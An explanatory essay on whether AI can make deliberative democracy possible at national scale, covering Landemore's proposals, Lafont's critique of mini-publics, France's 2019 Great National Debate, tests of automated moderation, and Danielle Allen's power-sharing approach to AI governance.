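# Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses? What political theorists argue

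## Why is it hard to include a whole nation in democratic deliberation?

Deliberative democracy is a theory about the legitimacy of laws, meaning their moral authority to be obeyed, including by people who opposed them. According to the theory, a law is legitimate only if it results from public, inclusive deliberation, in which people exchange reasons, treat one another as equals, and may change their minds.

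Philosophers developed the theory of deliberative democracy partly in response to aggregative accounts, which hold that a law is legitimate if it reflects what most people prefer. Suppose a town votes 60 to 40 to close its library. On an aggregative account, a fair count settles the matter. A deliberative democrat also asks whether the majority gave the minority reasons they could weigh and answer, and whether the minority had a real chance to win some of the majority over. The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, calls this mutual justification. Without it, she argues, the losers can only see themselves as coerced by others.

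Including a whole nation in deliberation is hard because talking takes time. If each of France's 67 million people spoke for one minute, the speeches would last 127 years. In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore puts the limit for deliberation somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred people. In the abstract of an Oxford talk, *Can AI help bridge the gap between quality deliberation and mass participation?*, she raises it to perhaps a few thousand. Past that point, a smaller group, usually elected representatives, has to deliberate for everyone else. Excluding nearly everybody is hard to justify under a theory that makes legitimacy depend on inclusion. Mass participation, the involvement of a large share of the population, is in tension with the quality of the discussion.

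Landemore thinks AI could ease this conflict, and she answers the title question of her chapter, *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, with a "qualified yes." Others, such as Danielle Allen of Harvard, start from power-sharing rather than discussion. The conflict is decades older than either proposal.

### Cohen's single conversation and Habermas's two tracks

Joshua Cohen, one of the first theorists of deliberative democracy, described in 1989 an association of citizens who justify its terms to one another "through public arguments and reasoning among equal citizens". This model treats a whole society like a seminar or a jury. As Landemore points out, Cohen's early account has no representatives and does not restrict the discussion to some of the citizens. There are two reasons for such a demanding standard. The first is respect, since people have the capacity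 and the right to understand the rules that bind them. The second is practical, and is stressed by theorists known as epistemic democrats, who expect inclusive discussion to pool what people know and so produce better laws.

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher, thought Cohen had asked for too much. He argued that deliberation could structure a political system but not a whole society, because "democratic procedure must be embedded in contexts it cannot itself regulate". Landemore reads this both as a point about feasibility and as a warning that people would lose the freedom to associate and to find their own concerns if every club, firm and friendship were subject to a political procedure.

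Habermas therefore divided public life into two tracks, which lets the whole nation take part without having to meet. The first track consists of parliament, the courts and the administrative agencies, where people deliberate under rules. Each participant may raise topics, criticise proposals and get a hearing, and a majority vote closes the discussion. The second track is everything outside these institutions, including newspapers, cafés and associations, where nobody is in charge. Habermas called what happens there "deliberation in the wild". It supplies the ideas and the agenda, and the formal institutions test the ideas and decide. What he called sluices, chiefly the media, the political parties and the pressure of public opinion, connect the two tracks, letting some concerns through and holding others back. A complaint about fuel prices might begin at a kitchen table, pass through a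 local association and a newspaper, and reach parliament as a party's amendment.

Landemore objects that nothing in the second track makes its agenda fair. People with money, time and access to the media are heard more than others, and some people are never heard. Habermas conceded that an unregulated public sphere is more exposed than a parliament to "unequally distributed social power", but he judged that unrestricted communication was worth the risk. He also assumed a background of economic equality and healthy media that no large democracy has. Even with that background, Landemore doubts that thousands of scattered conversations, none aimed at setting an agenda, would produce one. Officials are few enough to coordinate, which the vast public mostly cannot do, so influence tends to run from officials to the public.

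She then blames the resulting gap between what people want and what they get for the Trump vote, Brexit and France's Yellow Vest protests. Her argument doesn't establish this, since all three have many rival explanations. The narrower point that freedom from regulation does not guarantee equality holds without this claim.

### Can a few hundred people stand in for the rest?

James Fishkin, the American political scientist who devised the Deliberative Poll, accepts that the quality of deliberation conflicts with the number of people taking part, and he chooses quality. His method relies on sortition, the choosing of people for a public task by lottery, usually so that the group mirrors the population. The group is a mini-public, a small body of citizens that deliberates on a public question. A citizens' assembly is a large and lengthy mini-public. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers draw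 a random sample, measure its members' opinions, give them balanced briefing material, and have trained moderators lead their discussions. Members need not agree on anything. The organisers then measure their opinions again to estimate what the whole public would think if it had the same information and the same chance to talk.

Some evidence suggests that small groups can reach similar conclusions to large ones. Landemore cites Ireland, where about two thirds of voters backed legalising abortion in the 2018 referendum, close to the share in the citizens' assembly that had considered the question before them. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it is one match on one question. Fishkin also acknowledges that the method does not educate the whole country. Lafont quotes him as saying that it "leaves the rest of the population largely untouched".

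For Lafont, that admission is the whole problem, at least once anyone proposes to let a mini-public decide. A mini-public appeals because it is said to be both a mirror, since its members resemble the population, and a filter, since discussion turns their raw opinions into considered ones. Lafont argues that these two claims undermine each other. If an assembly of 100 people splits 65 to 35, a citizen outside it cannot assume that she would have joined the 65, because the 35 heard the same evidence and reached the opposite view. And if the filter worked, the members now know more than their neighbours and often disagree with them, so they no longer mirror the population they claim to speak for. Lafont calls obeying them anyway "blind deference".

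A defender might rely on the filter alone and argue that the assembly should rule because it judges better. Lafont replies that the mirror then loses its purpose. If the quality of judgment is what counts, she argues, the assembly could add foreign experts or exclude biased citizens, as courts do when they pick juries. It would also be hard to justify letting uninformed people vote in elections.

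Citizens need not defer blindly to an assembly. They can look at how it worked, read its reasons and decide how far to trust it. Lafont answers that a citizen who does this is trusting her own judgement and not the assembly, and that many who do the same will discover that the majority is against them. This seems right for binding decisions, but it has much less force when an assembly advises and the public then votes, as in Ireland. Advocates of binding assemblies worry instead that if voters have followed none of the discussion, their uninformed opinion will still decide the outcome.

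The two sides come apart most clearly over an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A country has lenient sentencing that works well, until an offender who was spared prison commits a horrific crime and politicians exploit the anger. Pettit would hand sentencing policy to a commission that includes ordinary citizens. Lafont would take the slower course of persuading the public, because a commission that bypasses the public leaves it just as easy to inflame next time. She points to Europe, where opposition to the death penalty is so settled that no campaign is likely to bring it back. She has no quarrel with mini-publics that feed such a debate. A minority could use one, for instance, to show that a representative sample came round to its view once informed, and so put pressure on a complacent majority. In a later reply to critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, she again defends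 these participatory uses over giving mini-publics power. Landemore has gone the other way. Her recent book argues for assemblies chosen by lot in place of elected legislatures, according to Wisdom of Crowds' *What If We Fired All the Politicians?*

Simone Chambers asked in 2009 whether deliberative democrats, absorbed in mini-publics, had abandoned mass democracy. She looks for a remedy in deliberative rhetoric, which is speech to large audiences that keeps an exchange of reasons going, even when it looks nothing like a moderated discussion. Its opposite is plebiscitary rhetoric. Landemore finds the idea useful as a standard for judging public speech but not as a plan, because it includes no method for getting politicians or broadcasters to talk that way. She also criticizes Lafont's suggestion that citizens can set off public deliberation by bringing grievances to a body like the US Supreme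 Court. Landemore objects that the judges are an appointed few and that they do the deliberating.

### France's Great National Debate

The French government once tried to include the whole nation in a debate. In late 2018, a new fuel tax set off the Yellow Vest protests across France. That December, President Emmanuel Macron announced a Great National Debate on four themes: taxation and public spending, the organisation of the state, the ecological transition, and democracy and citizenship. It ran for two months from 15 January 2019.

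Sébastien Lecornu, one of the two ministers who ran it, gave parliament a nearly final count that March, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Clôture du grand débat national*. A local news site printed the figures from the official presentation in April, in Nice Premium's *The “great debate” in directions and figures*. Camille Dobler, in *The 2019 Grand Débat national in France*, adds estimates for the channels where nobody counted heads. Together they give this picture:

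| Channel | Volume | People |
|---|---|---|
| Local meetings | 10,134 to 10,452 meetings | about 500,000 |
| Online platform | 1,932,881 contributions | 475,439 to 506,000 |
| Grievance books in town halls | over 16,000 municipalities | about 160,000 |
| Letters and emails | about 27,400 | about 27,000 |
| Assemblies chosen by lot | 21 assemblies | 1,404 |

Landemore conservatively estimates that 1.5% of the population took part, the low end of her range. She counts 500,000 people at meetings and between 500,000 and 1.5 million online, which makes 1 to 2 million people, or 1.5% to 3% of 67 million. The official counts of online contributors are at the bottom of her online range. Dobler reports a government total of 1.2 million people across all channels, about 1.8%, but this double-counts anyone who both went to a meeting and used the website. Édouard Philippe (2019) spoke of more than a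 million and a half people in *Restitution du Grand débat national*, his closing speech as prime minister, but gave no breakdown.

Her draft also gives two totals for online contributions, 1.9 million and 6 million. The official total is 1.9 million, made up of 1,364,000 completed sets of closed questions and 569,020 sets of free-text answers. The larger figure probably comes from counting every answer separately. *For more transparency in the automatic analysis of public consultations* (Bellet, Denis and colleagues, 2021) lists 78 open questions with the average number of replies to each, which comes to about 4.9 million answers in total.

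The people who came to the local meetings were not a cross-section of France. Dobler reports that researchers who handed out questionnaires there found an average age of 57. Men made up 55% of participants, 49% were retired, 62% had a higher-education degree and about three quarters owned their homes. The Yellow Vests were about ten years younger, more often women and more often tenants. So the people whose anger had prompted the debate largely stayed away from it. Meetings were also more common where Macron had more support. Of the municipalities where he had won over 30% in the first round of the 2017 election, 22% held a meeting, compared with only 1.2% of those where he had won under 12%. Municipality size may explain some of that gap, because villages held few meetings of any kind.

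Most participants did not deliberate either. A typical meeting lasted two hours and drew 45 people, so equal shares would have given each person less than three minutes to speak. In practice, some people took more than their share. Landemore, who watched some of the meetings, saw the usual hierarchies of age, gender and race reappear, with self-appointed chairs and no facilitators to share out speaking time. The political scientist Dimitri Courant (2019), in *Petit bilan du Grand Débat National*, describes a succession of monologues. When people at one table disagreed, someone remarked that there was no point in arguing because everyone could write what they liked on their own questionnaire.

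Users of the government's online platform filled in questionnaires but could not reply to one another or vote. The size of the crowd was not the reason. Some of the Yellow Vests ran a rival "True Debate" on software from the same company, and its roughly 45,000 participants could post arguments for and against each proposal and vote on them. The official guarantors of the government's debate had asked for a comment feature, but the organisers did not add one. France's experience is therefore poor evidence that a million people cannot deliberate online, since the government's platform did not allow them to.

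Landemore thinks the best discussions took place in the 21 assemblies chosen by lot, and Dobler agrees that these were the most interesting part. Members worked in groups of five to eight and drafted concrete proposals. But they heard no experts and had a day and a half, while Courant says a citizens' jury normally has three weekends. They presented their proposals to the full assembly without debating them there, then voted on all of them, including those on themes they had not discussed. By contrast, Ireland's assembly had six months of preparation and a year and a half for five issues.

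Recruitment was even weaker. The polling firm generated 800,000 random telephone numbers, and the final take-up was 0.49%, about one person in two hundred. Landemore's case for sortition depends on participation being compulsory or attractive enough that most people take part. When so few accept, the participants are self-selected despite the random draw, and quotas for age or occupation won't correct for the difference between people who will give up a weekend for politics and people who never would.

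Landemore still sees the exercise as something new, a third track between Habermas's two, where the public can deliberate in an organised way and set an agenda while formal institutions keep the power to decide. It also started conversations at home and at work among people who attended none of the events, though she does not claim that it was mass deliberation. Its link to decisions was also loose. Philippe said at the closing event that turning the results into compromises was the work of representative democracy. Landemore credits the process with some policy changes and with leading to a citizens' convention on climate, but Dobler, writing not long afterwards, could find no political outcome from the contributions themselves.

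Someone also had to read all the free-text answers, which came to 26.4 million words by the count of Ploux, Genay and Ploux-Chillès (2020) in *Les mots du Grand débat national*. Landemore describes the analysis as big data without AI, but Bellet and colleagues report that the firm in charge used its own AI methods to sort the text, with people stepping in at points it did not disclose. Bellet and colleagues tried several published methods on the same answers, using the official categories. The results differed from one method to another, and none came close to the official percentages. Checking answers by hand, they found that the official summary had understated some opinions and left out others that were more common than some it listed. The firm never published which answers it had put in which category, so citizens could not find out how it had counted theirs.

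## How would Hélène Landemore use AI to bring deliberation to millions?

Hélène Landemore thinks that using AI to read all the answers to the Great National Debate properly would not have addressed the main problem. In her working paper, she considers a scheme that Martin Hilbert described in 2009, in which citizens write out their political views in detail and an AI system merges them into a programme for politicians to carry out. She grants that this would give a far more detailed picture of opinion than a poll. But nobody in the scheme has to respond to anybody else, so the picture can start a deliberation but can't replace one.

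Landemore's "qualified yes" is therefore about AI that helps people talk to each other. The qualification is that a whole nation will never do so all at once, so her published chapter names two approximations, Mass Online Deliberation and Many Rotating Mini-publics.

### One online room for everybody

Cyril Velikanov, a retired Russian engineer, developed Mass Online Deliberation with a co-author. Thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, join a single online space, where they post proposals, comment on them, argue about them, rate them, and finally decide. Nobody could read everything, so an algorithm groups similar contributions and gives each participant an overview to help them find their way around. The algorithm also picks participants at random to moderate posts or judge their quality, and in a multilingual debate it finds volunteers who can translate.

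Velikanov insists on a single discussion in which each person addresses the whole community, unlike a Deliberative Poll, which splits people into small groups and combines the results afterwards. Landemore would automate more of the process than Velikanov does. Software would moderate, sort, edit and translate, and people would only have to judge how good a proposal is and whether they agree with it.

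She has several doubts about the model. Only the rating step has been tried, in a Finnish project on off-road traffic law, and nobody knows whether the rest would work for millions. In a crowd that large, people have little reason to make an effort, so most might only scroll through the comments and adjust some wording. People with unpopular views might go along with the emerging consensus.

The participants would also be volunteers. Velikanov isn't worried, because research on Deliberative Polls found that people who accepted an invitation differed little from those who declined. Landemore replies that those polls offer unusual incentives, and that other processes open to volunteers usually attract a skewed crowd. She admits that such a crowd can still do good work, as Wikipedia's editors do even though most are educated white men. Taiwan's government has also found workable compromises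 on issues such as Uber through Pol.is, a platform that maps agreement among written comments. But she is still wary of substituting a large group of volunteers for a random sample.

### Assemblies that keep reshuffling

Landemore's other model starts from the French assemblies chosen by lot. She imagines all 67 million people in France joining 670,000 assemblies of 100. Members talk in small groups and in full sessions, changing groups until each has spoken with all the others in the assembly. The organisers then randomly reassign everyone to new assemblies, which discuss the same issue again. In the pure version, this goes on until everyone has talked to everyone else.

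Landemore calls the pure version too time-consuming but doesn't calculate how long it would take, so the following estimates are not hers. A member of an assembly of 100 meets 99 people per round, so she would need at least 676,768 rounds to meet the other 66,999,999 people in France. If each round lasted a day and a half, as the French regional assemblies did, this would take about 2,800 years without a day off. Assemblies of 500 would reduce it to about 550 years. Both figures assume that nobody meets the same person twice. If groups of 100 were reshuffled at random, it would probably take something like 100,000 years for every pair to meet.

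Landemore therefore suggests that involving 10 to 15% of the population might be enough, if organisers reshuffle the assemblies "a sufficient number of times". In France, that means 6.7 to 10 million people, or 67,000 to 100,500 assemblies of 100 in each round.

Landemore arrives at this range by comparing deliberation with voting. People usually accept a referendum if at least half the electorate turns out. Deliberation asks more of people than voting does, so the bar should be lower than 50%, but higher than the 1.5% who joined the Great National Debate. The comparison gives no reason to choose 10% over other figures between those two. Landemore also notes that people who skip a referendum could have voted, while people who aren't drawn in a lottery had no choice. She answers that they were at least in the draw.

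She then suggests a better test, which is whether the assemblies enrol enough people to hear a wide range of views. But this requires far fewer people. If one person in 10,000 holds an unusual opinion, a random draw of about 46,000 people, or 0.07% of France, has a 99% chance of including at least one person who holds it. Organisers would need 6.7 million people only if they wanted the same chance of including an opinion held by about one person in 1.5 million. A representative sample doesn't have to be that large either, since a few thousand people drawn properly already mirror a country closely.

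The better case for a high threshold is that participation matters in itself. Critics complain that a few hundred people deliberate while millions watch, and Landemore replies that the number of rotating assemblies can keep growing. If 10% of the country took part, someone with 20 friends would have about an 88% chance of knowing a participant, compared with 26% if 1.5% took part, assuming the draw picks each friend independently. Most people could then ask someone they trust what had changed her mind. At least 85% of the country would still be outside the assemblies, but they would defer less blindly than Lafont fears.

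Filling the seats may be harder than justifying their number. If people accepted at the same rate as in the 2019 French draw, 0.49%, seating 6.7 million would mean inviting about 1.4 billion, twenty times the population of France. Her threshold is out of reach unless service is compulsory or well rewarded.

### What would the AI do?

Dividing 6.7 million people into groups of ten would create 670,000 conversations. France could hardly train that many facilitators, so Landemore proposes AI facilitators, software that runs a discussion by, for example, sharing out speaking time and prompting quiet members. Human facilitators are expensive and often biased, and she hopes software would be cheaper and more impartial. She would also use AI to translate, to check facts during the discussion, and to cluster arguments so people can see what others have already said. She is cautious about translation,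 because interpreters in political meetings sometimes have to explain the inequalities between speakers and side with the weaker ones.

People already do all of these jobs, but Landemore adds several that would require following thousands of conversations at once. AI could compare what people have said across assemblies, count the new ideas, and tell members when their discussion has become repetitive. It could score the quality of a discussion as it happens, using something like the Discourse Quality Index, which researchers use to rate political debates, and bring in a human supervisor if the score drops. It could show a group where its members stand, including dissenters. It could also share ideas between assemblies, either by reporting what one has agreed or by introducing a promising idea to another before it is forgotten.

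Software could find promising ideas by flagging those that spread fast. Landemore recognises that prejudice can spread fast too, and suggests that an ethics committee could review whatever the software flags. That committee would have a lot of power over which of its own ideas the public hears, and she doesn't say who would appoint it.

### Tests of automated moderation

Researchers at Stanford have tested the first of these jobs, facilitation. Landemore describes an early version of their moderator, "Alice", as closer to a smart clock than to an intelligent person. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the main experiment, which took place in 2021.

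NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited two representative samples of Americans. One sample of 962 people discussed climate and energy by video in 104 small groups, while a control group of 661 only filled in the questionnaires. The platform queued speakers for 45-second turns, nudged people who weren't speaking, intervened over uncivil language, and took each group through a list of proposals with arguments for and against. It polled members to decide whether they had covered a proposal well enough to move on.

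The participants' views shifted significantly on 66 of 72 questions, mostly towards doing more about climate change. On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, they moved significantly compared with the control group. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more, while Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. The effects may have lasted. A year later, participants who gave climate more importance were more likely to want a Democratic Congress, a link that barely existed in the control group. Deliberation made no such difference for crime, which the groups had not discussed.

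This is good evidence that people can deliberate without a human moderator in the room. It does not show that software moderates as well as a person, because the control group did not deliberate. Participants did rate the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators. But they also received balanced briefing materials and attended panel sessions, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the software. Reaching Landemore's lower threshold would require about 7,000 times as many people.

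The platform's designers have since kept its role modest. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes groups of ideally 8 to 15 people who run the conversation themselves instead of relying on a moderator persona. Landemore would probably like this, since she worries that facilitators micromanage people who should govern themselves.

Her working paper predates today's large language models, AI systems trained on text that can summarise, translate, answer questions and hold a conversation. Some newer platforms give these models a much bigger role. One from Stanford and MIT, which Washington, D.C. used in city proceedings in July 2025, engages each user in a Socratic dialogue, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). *Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments on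 this platform with 5,000 participants. In the first, the AI prompted people to explain the arguments for their own position, which moderated extreme views on a gun regulation more than reflective writing or help with grammar did. But these people were reasoning with a program rather than with each other, which at best prepares them for deliberation.

### What Landemore thinks now

Landemore has since become more radical about assemblies and more sceptical about online platforms. In her book *Politics Without Politicians*, she argues for replacing elected legislatures with a chamber chosen by lot, because elections favour people who are confident, pushy and usually rich. She would also hold fairly frequent referendums.

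In *Politics Without Politicians*, a 2026 interview with Claudia Chwalisz named after the book, Landemore says of mass online discussion where people post at different times that she has "a hard time calling that deliberation". She finds it useful but "more aggregative than deliberative", because people are not equally exposed to the arguments or equally able to respond. This puts much of Mass Online Deliberation, one of her two models, close to the opinion-merging scheme she had rejected. She still wants people to experiment with every approach, and she has warmed to assemblies that meet by video.

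She also puts much more weight on trust. At France's citizens' convention on climate, she watched the early sessions go in circles and wondered why the members didn't just deliberate. By the third session they were hugging and joking, and she concluded that the early sessions had not been wasted. She thinks that people reason well together only after they have formed a bond, which she calls civic love, and that bringing in AI before then won't be productive.

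This is hard to reconcile with her earlier plans. Software that detects repetition might have prompted the convention to wrap up just as its members were getting to know each other. Reshuffling is also a problem, because an assembly that breaks up after a day and a half has little time to build trust, whereas the convention had nine months. Longer rounds would help, but they would make the system even more expensive.

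Her latest practical test is in Connecticut, where a citizens' assembly of about 100 people spent the summer of 2026 discussing property taxes. Organisers sent 240,000 letters to recruit them. Landemore sat on a 17-member governance committee, whose members gave up their votes on 11 July and left the citizens to choose their own experts and organise their own time. CT Mirror (2026) reported when the assembly opened that its role was advisory.

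The members used their independence to refuse the state comptroller's request that they withhold their proposals until after the November election (Phaneuf, 2026, *Tax reform group to offer plan despite request to delay release*). In late October they called for motorway tolls and a surcharge on millionaires' earnings to pay for property tax relief, and for the state to take over all special education costs (Phaneuf, 2026, *Citizens' group wants tolls, tax on rich to finance property tax relief*). The next regular legislative session opens on 6 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether any of these proposals will become law.

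Connecticut also held an open online consultation for thousands more people, which *Consultation is now open for the Connecticut Citizen Assembly on Property Taxes* (2026) calls a "maxi-public". Landemore had considered pairing a single assembly with a consultation in her working paper, and found that it did not answer the complaint that too few people deliberate. Some assembly members seem to share that concern. *Citizens' group pledges big ideas to reform CT property tax* (Phaneuf, 2026) reports that they expect reform to bog down unless more than 100 citizens get involved, and that they see an unfamiliar public as a bigger obstacle than the politicians. Landemore says that solidarity between towns grows inside the assembly and can't appear "out of thin air outside". If so, the rest of Connecticut has missed that solidarity, which is the most important part of the process.

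In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang also proposed a global citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop. The assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments.

### Is a lottery ticket a share of power?

In *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of Landemore's book, the journalist Osita Nwanevu (2026) argues her system would disempower ordinary people along with politicians. Nwanevu objects to replacing "one person, one vote" with "one person, one lottery ticket", because a losing ticket is only a piece of paper. The United States has about 270 million adults. If a national assembly had 500 seats and replaced all its members every year, someone eligible for 60 years would have roughly a one in 9,000 chance of ever serving. Landemore points out that people would have better odds in state and local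 assemblies, but Nwanevu replies that a say on a bike lane doesn't make up for having no say on a war.

This is a serious problem for the book's proposal, in which referendums would be the only vote most people had left. It is less serious for the working paper's, in which at least one person in ten would take part and the assemblies would set the agenda while existing institutions kept the power to decide. Nwanevu treats the 10% threshold as part of the plan to abolish elections, but Landemore proposed it for a system that kept them.

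He also asks what happens if two randomly chosen assemblies reach different conclusions, perhaps because one has more eloquent members on one side or more people who know the subject. The French sociologist Dominique Schnapper argues that even the same people could reach a different conclusion if a different person spoke first. If so, an assembly's verdict depends partly on luck, which strengthens Lafont's case against deferring to it.

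Landemore's best reply is that in 2019, 12 of 18 French assemblies independently called for a new form of democratic governance to manage the green transition. This is suggestive, but the proposal was general, and a third of the assemblies made no such proposal. The assemblies drew their members from different regions, so they were not repeat samples of one population. They were also not fully independent, because organisers opened them with an hour-long presentation of the national debate's provisional results.

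She also cites polls on the climate convention's 14 main proposals. A majority of the public backed 13 of them, though by smaller margins than in the convention. The exception was a lower speed limit on motorways, which was also the least popular proposal within the convention. These polls are good evidence that an assembly need not be out of touch with the country, but they don't show that a second assembly would have come up with the same proposals.

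Some newer evidence favours the critics. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) covers two online Deliberative Polls across 32 countries, one with 6,342 people and one with 1,529. When people were ranked by their opinions before and after, the order changed more among those who deliberated than among those who only took the surveys, on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other. Someone who shares your views before deliberating is therefore an unreliable guide to what you would think afterwards.

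Landemore knows that organisers could settle the matter by running many assemblies at once, each drawn at random from the whole country, and seeing whether they agree. The organisers would have to keep the assemblies apart until each had reached its conclusions, so they could not use AI to carry ideas between them until then.

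## Does participation require a share of power, as Danielle Allen and others argue?

Even if dozens of assemblies reached the same conclusion, a government could ignore it. Connecticut's assembly only advises, so legislators can reject the tolls and tax surcharge it recommended. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, thinks justice requires citizens to share in governing, and that a chance to discuss the laws is only one part of that.

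### Why Allen thinks rights are not enough

In *Justice by Means of Democracy* (2023), Allen argues that liberals have neglected positive liberties, such as the rights to vote and to run for office, which let people take part in government. She thinks these matter just as much as negative liberties, such as freedom of religion and expression, which protect people from interference. She calls her view power-sharing liberalism. On this view, even if a benevolent dictator protected every negative liberty and passed excellent laws, the dictator's subjects would suffer an injustice, because they would have no part in making those laws.

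Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* that people flourish only if they are autonomous, meaning that they direct their own lives. Because everyone lives under laws and customs that other people help to make, they reason, nobody is fully autonomous without a chance to shape those rules, and only democracy offers everyone that chance. They add that people need enough economic security and influence at work to use that chance.

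One vote among millions almost never changes a law, so it isn't obvious that voting makes anyone much more autonomous. The argument for sharing power looks stronger if the point is to stop some people from ruling over the rest. Under Allen's principle of "difference without domination", groups may differ in wealth, religion or habits, as long as the differences don't give some people control over others. For example, most people at France's local meetings in 2019 owned their homes. That difference would become domination if homeowners could use such meetings to set housing rules that tenants had no way to contest.

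In *Setting the 2025-26 Agenda for the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation*, Allen gives two examples of power-sharing. Maryland's ENOUGH Initiative asks communities to form councils of parents, schools, health providers and safety officials, which make their own plans for local children instead of receiving one from the state. Utah's Digital Choice Act gives people ownership of their data and requires platforms to let them take it elsewhere. The Maryland councils fit her theory better. Utah users can threaten to leave a platform, which may make the company more attentive, but they get no say in how it is run, so by Allen's own argument they don't have a share in governing.

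### AI that adds to what people can do

Allen and six colleagues wrote an early critique of the way companies develop AI. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) objects to the goal of autonomous general intelligence, a machine that can do whatever people can without their help. Siddarth and colleagues call this goal unproductive, because developers end up chasing measures of how well a machine imitates a person, and dangerous, because it concentrates power and decisions in an engineering elite. They would rather fund tools that help people cooperate, and they cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as models.

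The first charge has held up poorly, since general-purpose models have turned out to be very useful. The second has held up better, and Allen expanded on it in *The Real Dangers of Generative AI* (Weyl and Allen 2024), which describes two threats to democracy. One is collapse, in which deepfakes and misinformation ruin the shared information that self-government depends on. The other is a "singularity", in which a few companies or governments gain power that nobody can hold to account.

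In *Prof. Allen*, an interview by Selcuk Gultasli, Allen says the companies mistakenly think of human intelligence as a single thing for machines to copy and overtake. She thinks people have many kinds of intelligence, and that technology should complement them. Her example is video calls on Zoom, which add to people's abilities without replacing any, because nobody can see across thousands of miles.

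This distinction is much harder to apply to a large language model, which mostly does things that people can already do. If a model summarises 500 objections to a new road, the summary complements a councillor's judgement when she uses it to find the objections worth reading in full, but replaces her judgement when she reads nothing else. Allen says the hard question is how to tell whether a technology strengthens or weakens human judgement. She wants evaluations of new models to cover this, but she doesn't propose a test.

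### What Allen asks of governments

The journal version of the roadmap, *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025), makes 17 recommendations. In the preprint, Allen and colleagues ask for a regulatory body that would coordinate existing agencies and license laboratories working on models with new capabilities. They want the US Department of Energy to build computing power independent of private companies, so the government can test models itself. They also want public money for uses of AI that markets neglect, and ethics training for some of the officials who work on AI.

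Regulation by experts would move power from companies to agencies, not to citizens, so the roadmap also includes changes to elections. Allen and her co-authors recommend ranked-choice or approval voting and non-partisan primaries, which they expect to reward candidates who build coalitions and to make AI-generated attack material less worthwhile. They also suggest that AI companies might put representative members of the public on their boards or regularly use citizens' assemblies to support decisions. These two ideas are very different by Allen's standards, because a board member has a vote, while a company can disregard an assembly it consults.

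In the interview, Allen puts even more weight on ordinary democratic reform, telling Gultasli that the United States first needs to reduce the influence of money in politics and restore voting rights. She says that devising regulations for technology companies is the easy part, but that these regulations will achieve little while the people in power are "in bed with the tech companies".

### Allen and her network on mass deliberation

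Allen welcomes AI in deliberation, but in these writings and interviews she offers no equivalent of Landemore's plan to involve a tenth of a country's people. Hudson reports in *Danielle Allen and Ezra Klein on A.I. and Deliberative Democracy* that in 2023 she and Klein, a journalist, discussed how technology might support "deliberative democracy structures that we have not yet set up". She has since praised Pol.is and vTaiwan, the Taiwanese consultation process that uses it, because people can write in their own words while software identifies common themes. She calls these tools deliberative, but Pol.is users vote on one another's statements and cannot reply to them, so Landemore would now probably call the process aggregative. The roadmap presents these tools as a way to improve representative government, whereas Landemore would now do without elected legislatures.

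Allen expects AI-generated material to make the internet so unreliable that people fall back on those they know, and trusted messages become harder to share widely. If she is right, that is a problem for anyone who wants a single online discussion among thousands, and assemblies in which people meet will become more valuable. Allen and Claudia Chwalisz led an InnovateUS workshop on such assemblies, *Citizen Assemblies and AI*, which covered using AI to select members, facilitate small groups and explain expert evidence.

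Allen also leads GETTING-Plurality (Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance), a research network of philosophers, social scientists, lawyers, computer scientists and technologists. The network studies how to govern new technology and how to use it in governing, given what the Ash Center's *Allen Lab* overview calls the plural nature of human intelligence. It is part of Allen's lab at Harvard's Ash Center, whose recent work includes a survey of the civic technology that Massachusetts towns use and an October 2026 report on AI in the midterm elections.

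None of this amounts to a joint position on mass deliberation. Hubbard and Stanger noted in the network's 2025 submission, *GETTING-Plurality Comments on White House OSTP AI Action Plan*, that the views were the authors' alone. The network's members include the philosopher Seth Lazar, who is sceptical about giving language models a role in formal democratic decisions and co-wrote *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024).

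The Ash Center also promotes a free course for public officials, InnovateUS's *Designing Democratic Engagement with AI*. Its twelve lessons take an official through a consultation, from choosing participants to reviewing what they submit. One lesson covers making somebody responsible for turning the results into decisions, and another covers showing participants that their contributions mattered. This is sensible advice that would have helped the organisers of France's national debate, but officials who share power voluntarily can also stop sharing it.

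### Groups that have to meet again

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argued in 2025 that people hold power through organised publics, which are lasting groups, such as movements, unions and parties, that form around a shared problem. They take the idea from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act together.

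They argue that a party that loses an election hands over power because it expects to compete again and has some chance of winning. Groups that will face each other for decades also have a reason to compromise. A hundred strangers chosen by lot have no such reason, since they go home when the assembly ends and can't promise anything on behalf of anyone else. Farrell and Han add that people mostly work out what they want by belonging to groups. They think advocates of mini-publics leave politics out of democracy by imagining individuals who set their own interests aside.

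Their first example is the algorithm that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys. The weight it gives to age or medical history can determine who lives. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to share it with patients and donors' families. It took them ten years to reach a compromise that most could accept, though few loved it.

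This case is good evidence that people with a lot at stake can settle a technical question together. It is weaker evidence against deliberation, because these people spent a decade giving each other reasons. People who will need a kidney in twenty years also have an interest in the rules, but most don't know it yet and so have not organised. Sortition could help fill this gap, because a random sample would include some of them.

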